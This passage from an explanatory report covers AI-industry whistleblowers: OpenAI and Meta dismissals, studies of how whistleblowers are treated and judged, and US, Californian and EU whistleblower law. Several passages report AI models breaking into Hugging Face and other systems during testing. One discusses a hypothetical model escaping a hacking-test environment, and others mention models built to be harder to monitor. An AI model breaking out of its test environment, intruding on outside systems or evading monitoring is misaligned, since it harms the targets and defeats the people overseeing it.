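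Wynn-Williams's publisher had signed no agreement with Meta, so it kept selling the book. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025, mostly about Facebook's dealings with China. That September, the British politician Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that the figure came from the 2017 agreement and that she had not had to pay anything so far. Even so, the risk of such a penalty would discourage most people from giving interviews.

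### Access limits, leak tracing and reorganisation

A company can also limit how many employees have access to information they could disclose. Facebook began restricting access to its internal research after Haugen's leak. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on a sensitive project could discuss it only with colleagues who had been let "into the tent". The company kept some technology on computers with no outside connection and controlled entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scanners. It was worried about foreign spies and about competitors copying its models.

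Worries about theft are reasonable, since a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the whole model. But a safety researcher without access to a project may never learn that its team skipped a test. Haugen could gather evidence about Instagram, where she had never worked, only because Facebook let its staff read each other's research.

When information does get out, companies look for the source. In February 2025, Meta dismissed about 20 employees for leaking and said it regularly reminded staff that leaks break its rules "no matter the intent". A year later, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were pasting news articles into a special version of ChatGPT that could search the company's documents, emails and Slack messages. It suggested which files a story had come from and who had access to them, though most of the people found this way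 will be innocent.

Platformer describes a gentler response, in which a company dissolves a critic's team in a reorganisation and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. It cites Haugen as an example, but she contacted a reporter on the day Facebook dissolved her team, so the reorganisation came before her disclosure and helped cause it.

### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

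In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Information could not establish what they had allegedly leaked. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the account Aschenbrenner gave later. He had written a memo criticising the company's security, and he says OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than just warned. The immediate cause was a document about safety that he had shared with outside researchers after removing the sensitive parts. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line in it about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

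Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, lost her job in January 2026. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, she had opposed the plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She doubted that OpenAI could keep the feature away from teenagers, and thought its defences against child-exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

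Her objections to the product and the complaint against her could both be genuine. Outsiders can't judge the complaint without the evidence behind it, which employers seldom publish, partly to protect the person who complained.

### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

OpenAI dismissed three more members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate how the company's models broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI asked to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang helped run the programme that wrote safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

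People outside OpenAI were already asking how much METR had been able to see. METR published its report in late August, and on 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that new reporting and research suggested the company "may have limited" the independent audit, and that the models' operation had been broader than the company had acknowledged.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust its work depends on. A week later, it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct,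 according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

The researchers replied on 8 October with posts on X and an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They described three rather different cases.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting, not in writing, that he was being removed because of how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, he argued that nobody at OpenAI had handled an investigation like this before, that the company was still writing its policies during the work, and that he tried to follow the policies in place at the time.

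Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can sometimes catch misbehaviour by reading it. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, had kept his managers informed, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

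Wang said OpenAI told her the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had permission to access it to help with recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it. The department didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking material for an article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make it harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said OpenAI had never raised this allegation with them.

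OpenAI has not said publicly which information each of them mishandled, who received it, which rule this broke or whether it did any harm. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because Korbak could have sent METR something that a rule forbade while believing that his job required it. Wang's account should be the easiest to check, because her requests to the IT department and her message to the executive would have left records. METR presumably knows what Korbak told it, although it may have promised to keep that confidential.

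An employer can have good reasons for not publishing the details of someone's alleged misconduct, but the researchers' main complaint is that the colleagues they left behind can't tell which conversations with outsiders are now forbidden. Two years earlier, Aschenbrenner had said that sharing documents with outside researchers was normal at OpenAI and that he had removed the sensitive parts. Only OpenAI can show whether it failed to make its rules clear after his case or these employees knew the rules and broke them.

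The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. It also asked the company to avoid changes that make its models harder to monitor, and to keep Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. The three feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut METR off. OpenAI denied abandoning its commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

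### What companies have a right to protect

Some secrecy also protects the public. Anyone who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards, and a detailed account of an unfixed security flaw helps attackers as well as regulators. Internal files often contain users' messages or the names of junior staff who never chose to enter a public dispute, which is why outside experts helped redact Haugen's documents before publication.

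Trust among colleagues matters too. People who expect their memos to be leaked to the press write fewer candid ones, and the company then makes worse decisions and keeps a less complete record of them. An executive whose assistant reads their private email has a fair complaint, even if the assistant works on safety. The "right to warn" letter accepted that critics should protect trade secrets.

These interests justify some restraints much better than others. A confidentiality agreement protects a secret training method, and a limit on who can open a file protects users' data. A non-disparagement agreement adds almost no protection for secrets or data, because it mainly stops people from giving opinions or repeating what is already public. OpenAI's old exit agreement therefore had very little to do with security, though the company's rules on what staff may send to METR could have a lot to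 do with it.

### How often whistleblowers suffer

Beri and Baker tried to measure what happens to whistleblowers across many industries. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic work, and recorded 58 facts about the person, the employer and what followed.

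At least 17 of the 30 people (57%) suffered retaliation. If every unclear case also involved it, the number would be 20 (67%). Many of the results are ranges like this because facts were left blank when the evidence was unclear.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Had a moral motive, at least in part | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Reported first inside the organisation | 50% |
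| Made their last report to an outside party | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |
| Helped their career | 17–30% |

Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts and looking at what each person stood to gain. Since at least 87% had a moral motive and a third had a grudge, some must have had both. A company that shows its critic is resentful therefore hasn't shown that the critic is insincere, let alone wrong. The low figure for financial motives doesn't mean that money has no effect, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

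The sample limits how far these numbers generalise, because all 30 people became well known for their disclosures. Neither list could include people whose managers frightened them into silence, or people whose employers thanked them and quietly fixed the problem. If retaliation made some of the cases newsworthy, the figure of 57–67% is too high for whistleblowers in general. It could also be too low, because it misses people whose employers silenced them before anyone heard.

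About one in five workers who speak out suffer retaliation, according to research by the campaign group Transparency International cited in *When whistleblower retaliation backfires* (Kenny and Gaffney, 2025). The rate among Beri and Baker's famous cases is about three times as high. The two figures probably describe different groups, and an AI researcher who goes to a newspaper has more in common with the famous cases than with a worker who reports a faulty fire door to a manager.

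The sample is also small enough for chance to matter. Even in a representative group of 30, 17 known cases of retaliation would be consistent with a true rate from about 40% to a little over 70%. Government bodies made up 43% of the employers, and every case predates the frontier AI companies' disputes of the 2020s.

### When punishment backfires

Retaliation sometimes harms the employer more than the critic. Kenny and Gaffney call this "reprisal reversal", in which an attempt to discredit a whistleblower strengthens the whistleblower's standing and weakens the employer's. They developed the idea from the case of Chris Smalls, who supervised more than 60 people at an Amazon warehouse in New York. They studied 229 newspaper articles and broadcast transcripts, along with other coverage, and interviewed Smalls twice.

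In March 2020 Smalls and his colleagues complained that Amazon was not protecting them from Covid-19. Human resources did not respond, so the workers spent days raising the matter in the cafeteria and at managers' meetings. Amazon sent Smalls home to quarantine on 28 March. He returned two days later to lead a walkout, and the company dismissed him by telephone about two hours afterwards.

Amazon said it fired Smalls because he had endangered colleagues by breaking a paid 14-day quarantine. Smalls replied that the company had imposed the quarantine almost three weeks after his exposure to the virus. Messages leaked later show that some of Amazon's human resources staff had doubts on the day he was fired. One wrote that the dismissal was "going to be perceived as retaliation".

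Three days after the walkout, notes from a meeting of senior executives leaked. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, had sent them to about a thousand colleagues by mistake. In them he called Smalls "not smart, or articulate" and proposed making him the face of the whole union movement. Zapolsky, who is white, said he had let his emotions get the better of him, but many people read the remark about Smalls, who is black, as racist. Members of Congress took up Smalls's cause, and a vice-president, Tim Bray, resigned in protest. Smalls did become the face of the movement, and in 2022 he led a successful union drive at the warehouse.

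Kenny and Gaffney identify several things that made the attack backfire. Smalls quickly used each of Amazon's mistakes, telling reporters about the firing at once. The leak exposed a prejudice that would normally have stayed private, which gave people another reason to support him. Social media and the press then spread the story before Amazon could establish its own version.

They chose this case because the reversal was so dramatic, and they stress that smear campaigns usually work. Smalls was helped by a lawyer's misaddressed email and by the pandemic, which made warehouse safety front-page news. His supporters demanded his reinstatement, but he did not get his old job back.

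Similar effects may have helped some technology insiders. *Careless People* sold about 60,000 copies in its first week in the United States, after Meta's order received wide news coverage, though a memoir about Facebook's leaders might have sold well anyway. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up nearly $2 million also made it harder to suggest that he was criticising OpenAI for personal gain. Beiermeister did not receive similar public support after her dismissal, perhaps because the public could not see the complaint against her or any obvious injustice.

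### Policies for raising concerns

AI companies now publish some promises about how they will treat employees who object. In October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements, OpenAI released its policy on raising concerns. The policy prohibits retaliation, describes an anonymous hotline, and tells staff that they may report to government agencies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

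Anthropic put similar promises into its responsible scaling policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more powerful models. The October 2024 version lets staff anonymously report possible violations to the executive in charge of the policy, and Anthropic promises a route to the board for complaints about that executive. The policy also requires any non-disparagement clause to leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists, which would have ruled out OpenAI's old agreement.

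An internal channel works better if whoever receives the reports is independent of the managers who want to launch the product. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the risk policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The typical company scored 20% on governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most policies did not mention an executive dedicated to risk. The scores cover only written policies, so some companies may do better in practice, but an employee deciding whether to trust a hotline often has only the written policy to judge by.

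Most of these policies also assume that an employee wants to report a violation. But Korbak had to talk to outsiders every day for his work, and needed to know in advance what he could tell them.

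## What the law protects

A company can change its own policy on raising concerns, so an employee who expects retaliation needs to know what a court would enforce. American employers can usually dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An employee has a claim only if a statute covers their job, the subject of their report and the person they told.

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI company in San Francisco is preparing to test how well a new model can hack. She notices a gap in the test environment and reasonably believes the model could use it to reach outside computers. Nothing has happened yet, and she can't name a law the company is breaking. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government. They think it's unclear whether the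 law would have protected that employee.

The engineer's position depends on which law applies and whom she tells.

| Law | Her manager | A regulator | A newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal) | No | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Only if the company misled investors | Only if the company misled investors | No |
| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | No | Only the SEC, on securities matters | No |
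| California's general statute | Only if she finds a broken law | Only if she finds a broken law | No |
| New York's statute, if she works there | Probably | Probably, once she has told the company | No |
| California's SB 53 | Only if the danger is catastrophic | Only if the danger is catastrophic | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, if she works there | Only for a breach of EU law | Only for a breach of EU law | Sometimes |
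| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Probably | Probably | No |

### Federal law

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. It would protect a civil servant who ran the same test for a federal agency, but it doesn't cover her because she isn't a government employee.

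Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. It protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against investors, or breaches of the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that this can include people at listed companies with AI products. The engineer could use the law if her employer had told investors that its tests were sealed off from the internet and the statement was important enough to affect their decisions. Haugen's lawyers made a similar argument about Facebook. The law would not protect the engineer if she went to a newspaper, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2011, in a case against Boeing, that it does not cover leaks to the press.

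The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added rewards and more generous compensation. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so someone who tells only a manager can't use it. The SEC also forbids companies to use contracts to keep people from contacting it, and the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements was based on that rule.

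### California and New York

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. They must report it to a government body or to someone at work with authority over them or the problem. The statute doesn't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. It also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for safety, according to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the think tank LawAI.

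The engineer would be much better off in her company's New York office. New York law protects employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. She would normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to a public body, except in cases such as imminent danger.

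California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, partly closed this gap. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects warnings about danger only when they come from "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer probably qualifies because she runs hacking tests. A colleague who works on the model's training data and hears about the problem over lunch might not. LawAI expects that courts may have to decide whom the definition covers.

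She also has to reasonably believe that the danger results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
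- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

Her worry easily fits the last two descriptions, but the harm may be too small. If she expects the model to break into 100 companies and cost each $5 million, the total is $500 million, and SB 53 does not protect her warning. A small chance of a much larger disaster might qualify, because the Act sets a minimum for the harm but no exact minimum for its probability. LawAI worries that employees who can't confidently make this estimate will stay quiet.

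SB 53's other rules may help her more. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks. Breaking these rules violates California law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to the government. If the framework promises to isolate dangerous tests from the internet and the company fails to do so, the engineer can point to a law it broke. LawAI considers this increase in reportable safety problems the Act's major success. It also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

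Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised the channel and the requirement to tell staff about their rights. But employees need only good faith to use the channel, while they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone with a sincere but weak suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

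If the company fired the engineer, she would first have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule would help employees in disputes like Ryan Beiermeister's at OpenAI, where the employer gives an unrelated reason. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial amount for a company with $500 million in revenue. She could also sue for damages.

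Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that amendments to SB 53 shortly before it passed narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) dates the Assembly's amendments to 5 September, less than four weeks before the governor signed the bill, and describes the protections as "enhanced". They are stronger than those in a general statute that doesn't cover lawful dangers, but the final text leaves out many of the people who might see such dangers. That June, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation, so an evaluator who spotted the same gap as the engineer would be less protected than she is.

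### Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports about breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The directive protects contractors, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks such protection would matter in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

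The engineer would still need a breach to report, although the directive also covers breaches that are very likely to happen. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a badly isolated hacking test might show that a company is failing to do so. However, the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and her employer would probably argue that the exemption applies. The directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so she would struggle to use it from San Francisco, while a colleague in a Paris or Dublin office would have a better chance.

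The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can send them questions through an encrypted inbox. For about the first eight months, the EU whistleblower directive did not yet cover breaches of the AI Act.

### Proposals in Congress

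The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, a bill before the US Senate, would give private-sector AI workers protections close to those civil servants have. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. One of them, the Democrat Chris Coons, said that technology companies know far more about the dangers of their products than regulators or independent researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

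The bill covers current and former employees and contractors. They could report a breach of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could tell a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress.

Courts have already interpreted "substantial and specific" in cases about government staff. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers, and that a busy parkway near Washington often had two on patrol instead of four. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be, and in 2010 it ruled that she had disclosed a substantial and specific danger. The harm in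 her case was extra car accidents, which are far below SB 53's threshold.

The engineer would have a fairly good case on those criteria. She can point to a particular gap, a test with a date and, since July 2026, real break-ins by models under test. Jacob Coxon's warning about superintelligence would probably fail, because he could not say which system would cause the harm or when. The bill's reference to a *failure to respond* to a danger might still cause the engineer trouble, because a company can argue that it has not failed to respond to something nobody had noticed. She would be safer if she told her manager first and kept a record of the answer.

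If the company punished her, she could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department reached no final decision within 180 days. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages, including her legal costs. No contract could take these rights away, including one with an arbitration clause. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* places the bill in a line of laws for particular industries, including nuclear power in 1978 and later the airlines. AIWI supports the bill but wants it to cover more people.

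The bill went to a Senate committee the day it was introduced and has not become law. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, but the original bill already includes them.

The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate's version failed to reach the floor in a 50–46 vote, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's text with a Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The amendment's best remaining chance was for negotiators to add it while reconciling the two texts,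 which Congress usually finishes doing in December. Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed will lapse when a new Congress begins in January 2027.

The Great American AI Act would do less for the engineer. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, so she would again need a violation to report. The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development for three years, and SB 53 is one of the laws most at risk. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

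On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, without the whistleblower section, an omission that the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* criticized. The bill would require developers to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if it hurt no one, and would let members of the public submit reports too. The engineer could use the same channel, but nothing in the bill would stop her employer from firing her for it. California's general statute might protect her if the company had hidden an escape that federal law required it to report. In early December 2026, Transformer listed a revised FRONTIER Act among the main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which was law.

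### Trade secrets and false reports

Companies reasonably worry that a report could expose valuable secrets. A 2016 federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. This addresses most of the companies' concern when the report goes to a regulator. But the law does not protect an engineer who suspects a danger but not a violation.

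In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues that companies' ownership of their algorithms, and the secrecy it allows, keeps outsiders from finding discrimination in them, and that protecting whistleblowers would help. The EU directive sets a workable limit by letting people disclose a trade secret if they have reasonable grounds to think this is necessary to reveal a breach. The engineer can describe the gap in the test environment without handing over the model's weights or the company's training methods.

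Honest mistakes are harder to avoid. For example, an employee may not know that another team has blocked the connection that worries her. If she tells her manager, they may find this out in an afternoon, whereas a regulator's investigation could delay a launch for weeks. The reasonable-belief test would still protect her, which is fair because nobody can be certain what an untested model will do. The test does not protect people who knowingly make false reports, and EU countries must penalise them.

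An employee who expects to lose their job for poor work could still file a plausible report for protection. The company would then have to meet the higher standard of proof to dismiss them. It can do that with dated records of the poor work, but would struggle if the manager kept none.

### Whether to protect the press

The strongest reason to protect disclosures to journalists is that officials may be unable to act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The engineer could do everything correctly and still have nobody act on her report. OpenAI, by contrast, released former employees from its exit agreements within days of a news story.

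The main argument against protecting disclosures to the press is that an article about a security gap could reach attackers before the company had fixed it. A reporter may not be able to judge which details are dangerous. Under S. 1792, a member of Congress is a partial substitute for a reporter, since senators can question a company in public and still keep technical details to themselves.

The EU directive protects people who go public if they have already reported to the authorities and received no appropriate response within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public sooner if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or that the authorities would punish or ignore them. This seems better than always protecting people who go public or never protecting them. An engineer worried about a test that starts on Monday couldn't wait three months, but the exception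 for imminent danger might cover her. American law already protects some people who go public, since Chambers won her case after talking to a newspaper.

### Disputes that no statute covers

Bloch-Wehba calls the existing protections for technology whistleblowers "partial and haphazard", and says the law often lets companies retaliate against internal critics, leakers and people who organise their colleagues. Past disputes support this. American statutes roughly expect a whistleblower to tell an official about fraud or imminent danger. Timnit Gebru instead wrote a research paper, and Alex Turner lobbied against a contract that was probably lawful. Sophie Zhang did find deception, but Facebook's users ran the fake Pages, so she would have had trouble showing that Facebook itself had broken a law.

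Bloch-Wehba wants broader protection as one part of regulating the industry, but does not think it can replace rules that make companies disclose information systematically. Many problems have no insider willing to speak about them. Disclosure rules also make an insider's report more useful. Under SB 53, for example, a company has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, and its employees can then tell the state if that account is false.

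### Rewards and a whistleblower office

Protection from retaliation at best restores what a whistleblower had before. Beri and Baker propose an AI whistleblower office that would collect and investigate reports from the whole industry and also pay each successful whistleblower a share of the resulting penalty. They suggest 10–30%, as the SEC pays. The SEC's programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

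The proposal would let people report anonymously through a lawyer or a website, and get advice if they are unsure whether they have enough evidence. It also includes special visas for foreign whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal to a researcher whose right to stay in the country depends on the job. The proposed office might take time to become useful, since similar programmes started slowly, possibly because few people had heard of them.

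Financial rewards might attract worse reports, or tempt people to wait while a violation grows. Beri and Baker cite a study of drug industry whistleblowers who could claim 15–25% of what the government recovered. The whistleblowers' main motives were still integrity, justice and altruism, so rewards don't seem to replace moral motives. But the study covered people who had already come forward, so it can't show how many others the money would have persuaded.

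The size of a reward would depend on the fine. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so the reward for a maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk. The Great American AI Act draft would allow up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The reward for a 30-day violation that drew the maximum fine would be $3 million to $9 million, which might change the decision of someone with a lot of shares.

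The engineer would get nothing in either case, because a company that breaks no law pays no penalty. An office could offer fixed payments for warnings that lead a company to fix a serious danger. To judge for itself whether the gap in her test environment was serious, the office would need staff who understand such systems about as well as she does.

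## Who is believed, and who gains from warning

Even insiders with full legal protection have to persuade the public. People have some good reasons to trust them. Frances Haugen had read Facebook research that almost nobody arguing about it outside the company had seen. When Sean Parker said that Facebook's creators had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology, he was accusing himself, and people seldom invent stories that make them look bad. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, and he is unlikely to have done that if he doubted his own warning.

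But a sacrifice only shows that someone is sincere, and sincere people can be wrong. Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google over his claim that a chatbot was sentient, and most researchers still rejected his evidence.

### Experiments on how people judge whistleblowers

In a German experiment, 742 people imagined working at a hospital where a doctor was billing insurers for services that patients never received. Each person then read one of four versions of what a colleague, Dr Bauer, did when he found out, and rated Bauer's moral character from 1 to 6.

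| What Dr Bauer did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Told the hospital's compliance department | 4.07 |
| Told the authorities | 3.87 |
| Told a national newspaper | 2.83 |
| Kept it to himself | 2.64 |

People rated Bauer barely higher when he went to the newspaper than when he said nothing. Those who thought he wanted to do the right thing rated him much higher, and those who suspected he wanted some advantage for himself rated him lower.

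This may be less discouraging than it looks for anyone thinking of calling a reporter, because the story never mentioned whether Bauer had raised the problem with the hospital first. Sophie Zhang and Arturo Béjar both complained inside Facebook long before they went public, and people might have judged Bauer more kindly if the story had said he did the same. Readers of the story also knew that the fraud was real, so they were judging his character rather than deciding whether to believe him.

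*Stakeholders' Attributions of Whistleblowers* (2022) comes closer to measuring belief. Members of student fraternities and sororities, and a separate group of university alumni, judged whistleblowers, some of whom had taken part in the wrongdoing. Both groups found those who had not taken part more likeable and more credible. The fraternity and sorority members also judged whistleblowers with selfish motives more harshly. A confession like Parker's is good evidence because it harms the person making it, but part of that harm is that audiences trust him less.

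*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (2020) reports an online experiment in which investigators judged anonymous whistleblowers less credible than those who identified themselves. AI company staff who warn anonymously may face the same problem, although none of these experiments was designed to study technology companies or predictions of future harm.

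### Haugen, Zhang and unequal attention

Zhang spoke out before Haugen but is much less famous. The Conversationalist (2021) points out that the US Senate did not invite Zhang to a special hearing, and that the big television news programmes ignored her until people complained about the difference. Facebook had also pressed the company hosting her website to take it down.

According to the article, prejudice was partly to blame, since Haugen is a white woman who is not transgender and Zhang is a trans woman. In its account, Haugen's message was also easier for politicians to accept, because she asked for more oversight of Facebook, while Zhang accused the company of refusing to spend what it would take to protect people in poorer countries. American senators and editors may worry more about their daughters on Instagram than about elections in Honduras. Zhang's own explanation was that she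 is "not charismatic" and would rather stay at home with her cats.

Haugen also had thousands of pages on many subjects, a newspaper series that ran for weeks before she gave her name, and a public relations firm. Any of these could explain much of the gap, but comparing only two people can't show how much each one mattered.

Anika Collier Navaroli is another useful comparison because she warned about American politics. As a senior policy official at Twitter, she repeatedly told its leaders before 6 January 2021 that posts about Donald Trump's rally could lead to violence. According to The Markup's *Whistleblowing While Black* (2024), she first testified to Congress as "J. Smith", and a news organisation wrongly reported that J. Smith was a man. After she made her name public in September 2022, she received racist and sexist abuse, including death threats. Haugen, by contrast, was a guest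 at a State of the Union address, and she and two other white women, Chelsey Glasson and Susan Fowler, got book deals.

Lawyers who work with whistleblowers told The Markup that Black women often face a worse backlash and that people are less inclined to listen to them. The lawyers were speaking from experience and gave no figures. The case of Timnit Gebru, who is a Black woman, only partly supports their account. Her departure from Google drew wide coverage and a protest letter from thousands of colleagues, but she also described a campaign of harassment with a "specific strand of vitriol".

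It is harder to say whether women are over-represented among technology whistleblowers. *Why are so many big tech whistleblowers women?* (Berman and Lundquist, 2022) observes that women seem to make up a far larger share of the famous cases than of the industry's workforce. It puts women at about 25% of technology staff at Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and suggests that people who feel like outsiders at a company may feel less obliged to protect it.

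The two researchers acknowledge that the data can't confirm the pattern, because most whistleblowing is confidential. Surveys that ask people what they would do show no clear difference between men and women, though women appear more willing to report when they can report confidentially. Jennifer Gibson, a lawyer at The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, has found that women raise concerns less often than men, perhaps because fewer are in a position to take the risk. The pattern and Gibson's finding could both be right if the press pays more attention to the women who do come forward.

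Whether women are overrepresented among insiders who warn the public depends partly on which insiders are counted. Seven well-known insiders took complaints about Facebook or Meta to legislators or a court between 2021 and 2025, and four of them (Haugen, Zhang, Sarah Wynn-Williams and Cayce Savage) are women. If a quarter of possible whistleblowers were women, chance would produce four or more out of seven about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of overrepresentation, especially since the list includes only people who became famous. Most of the researchers who have left frontier AI companies with public warnings are men, though Zoë Hitzig and Caitlin Kalinowski are among the exceptions.

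### The "prodigal tech bro"

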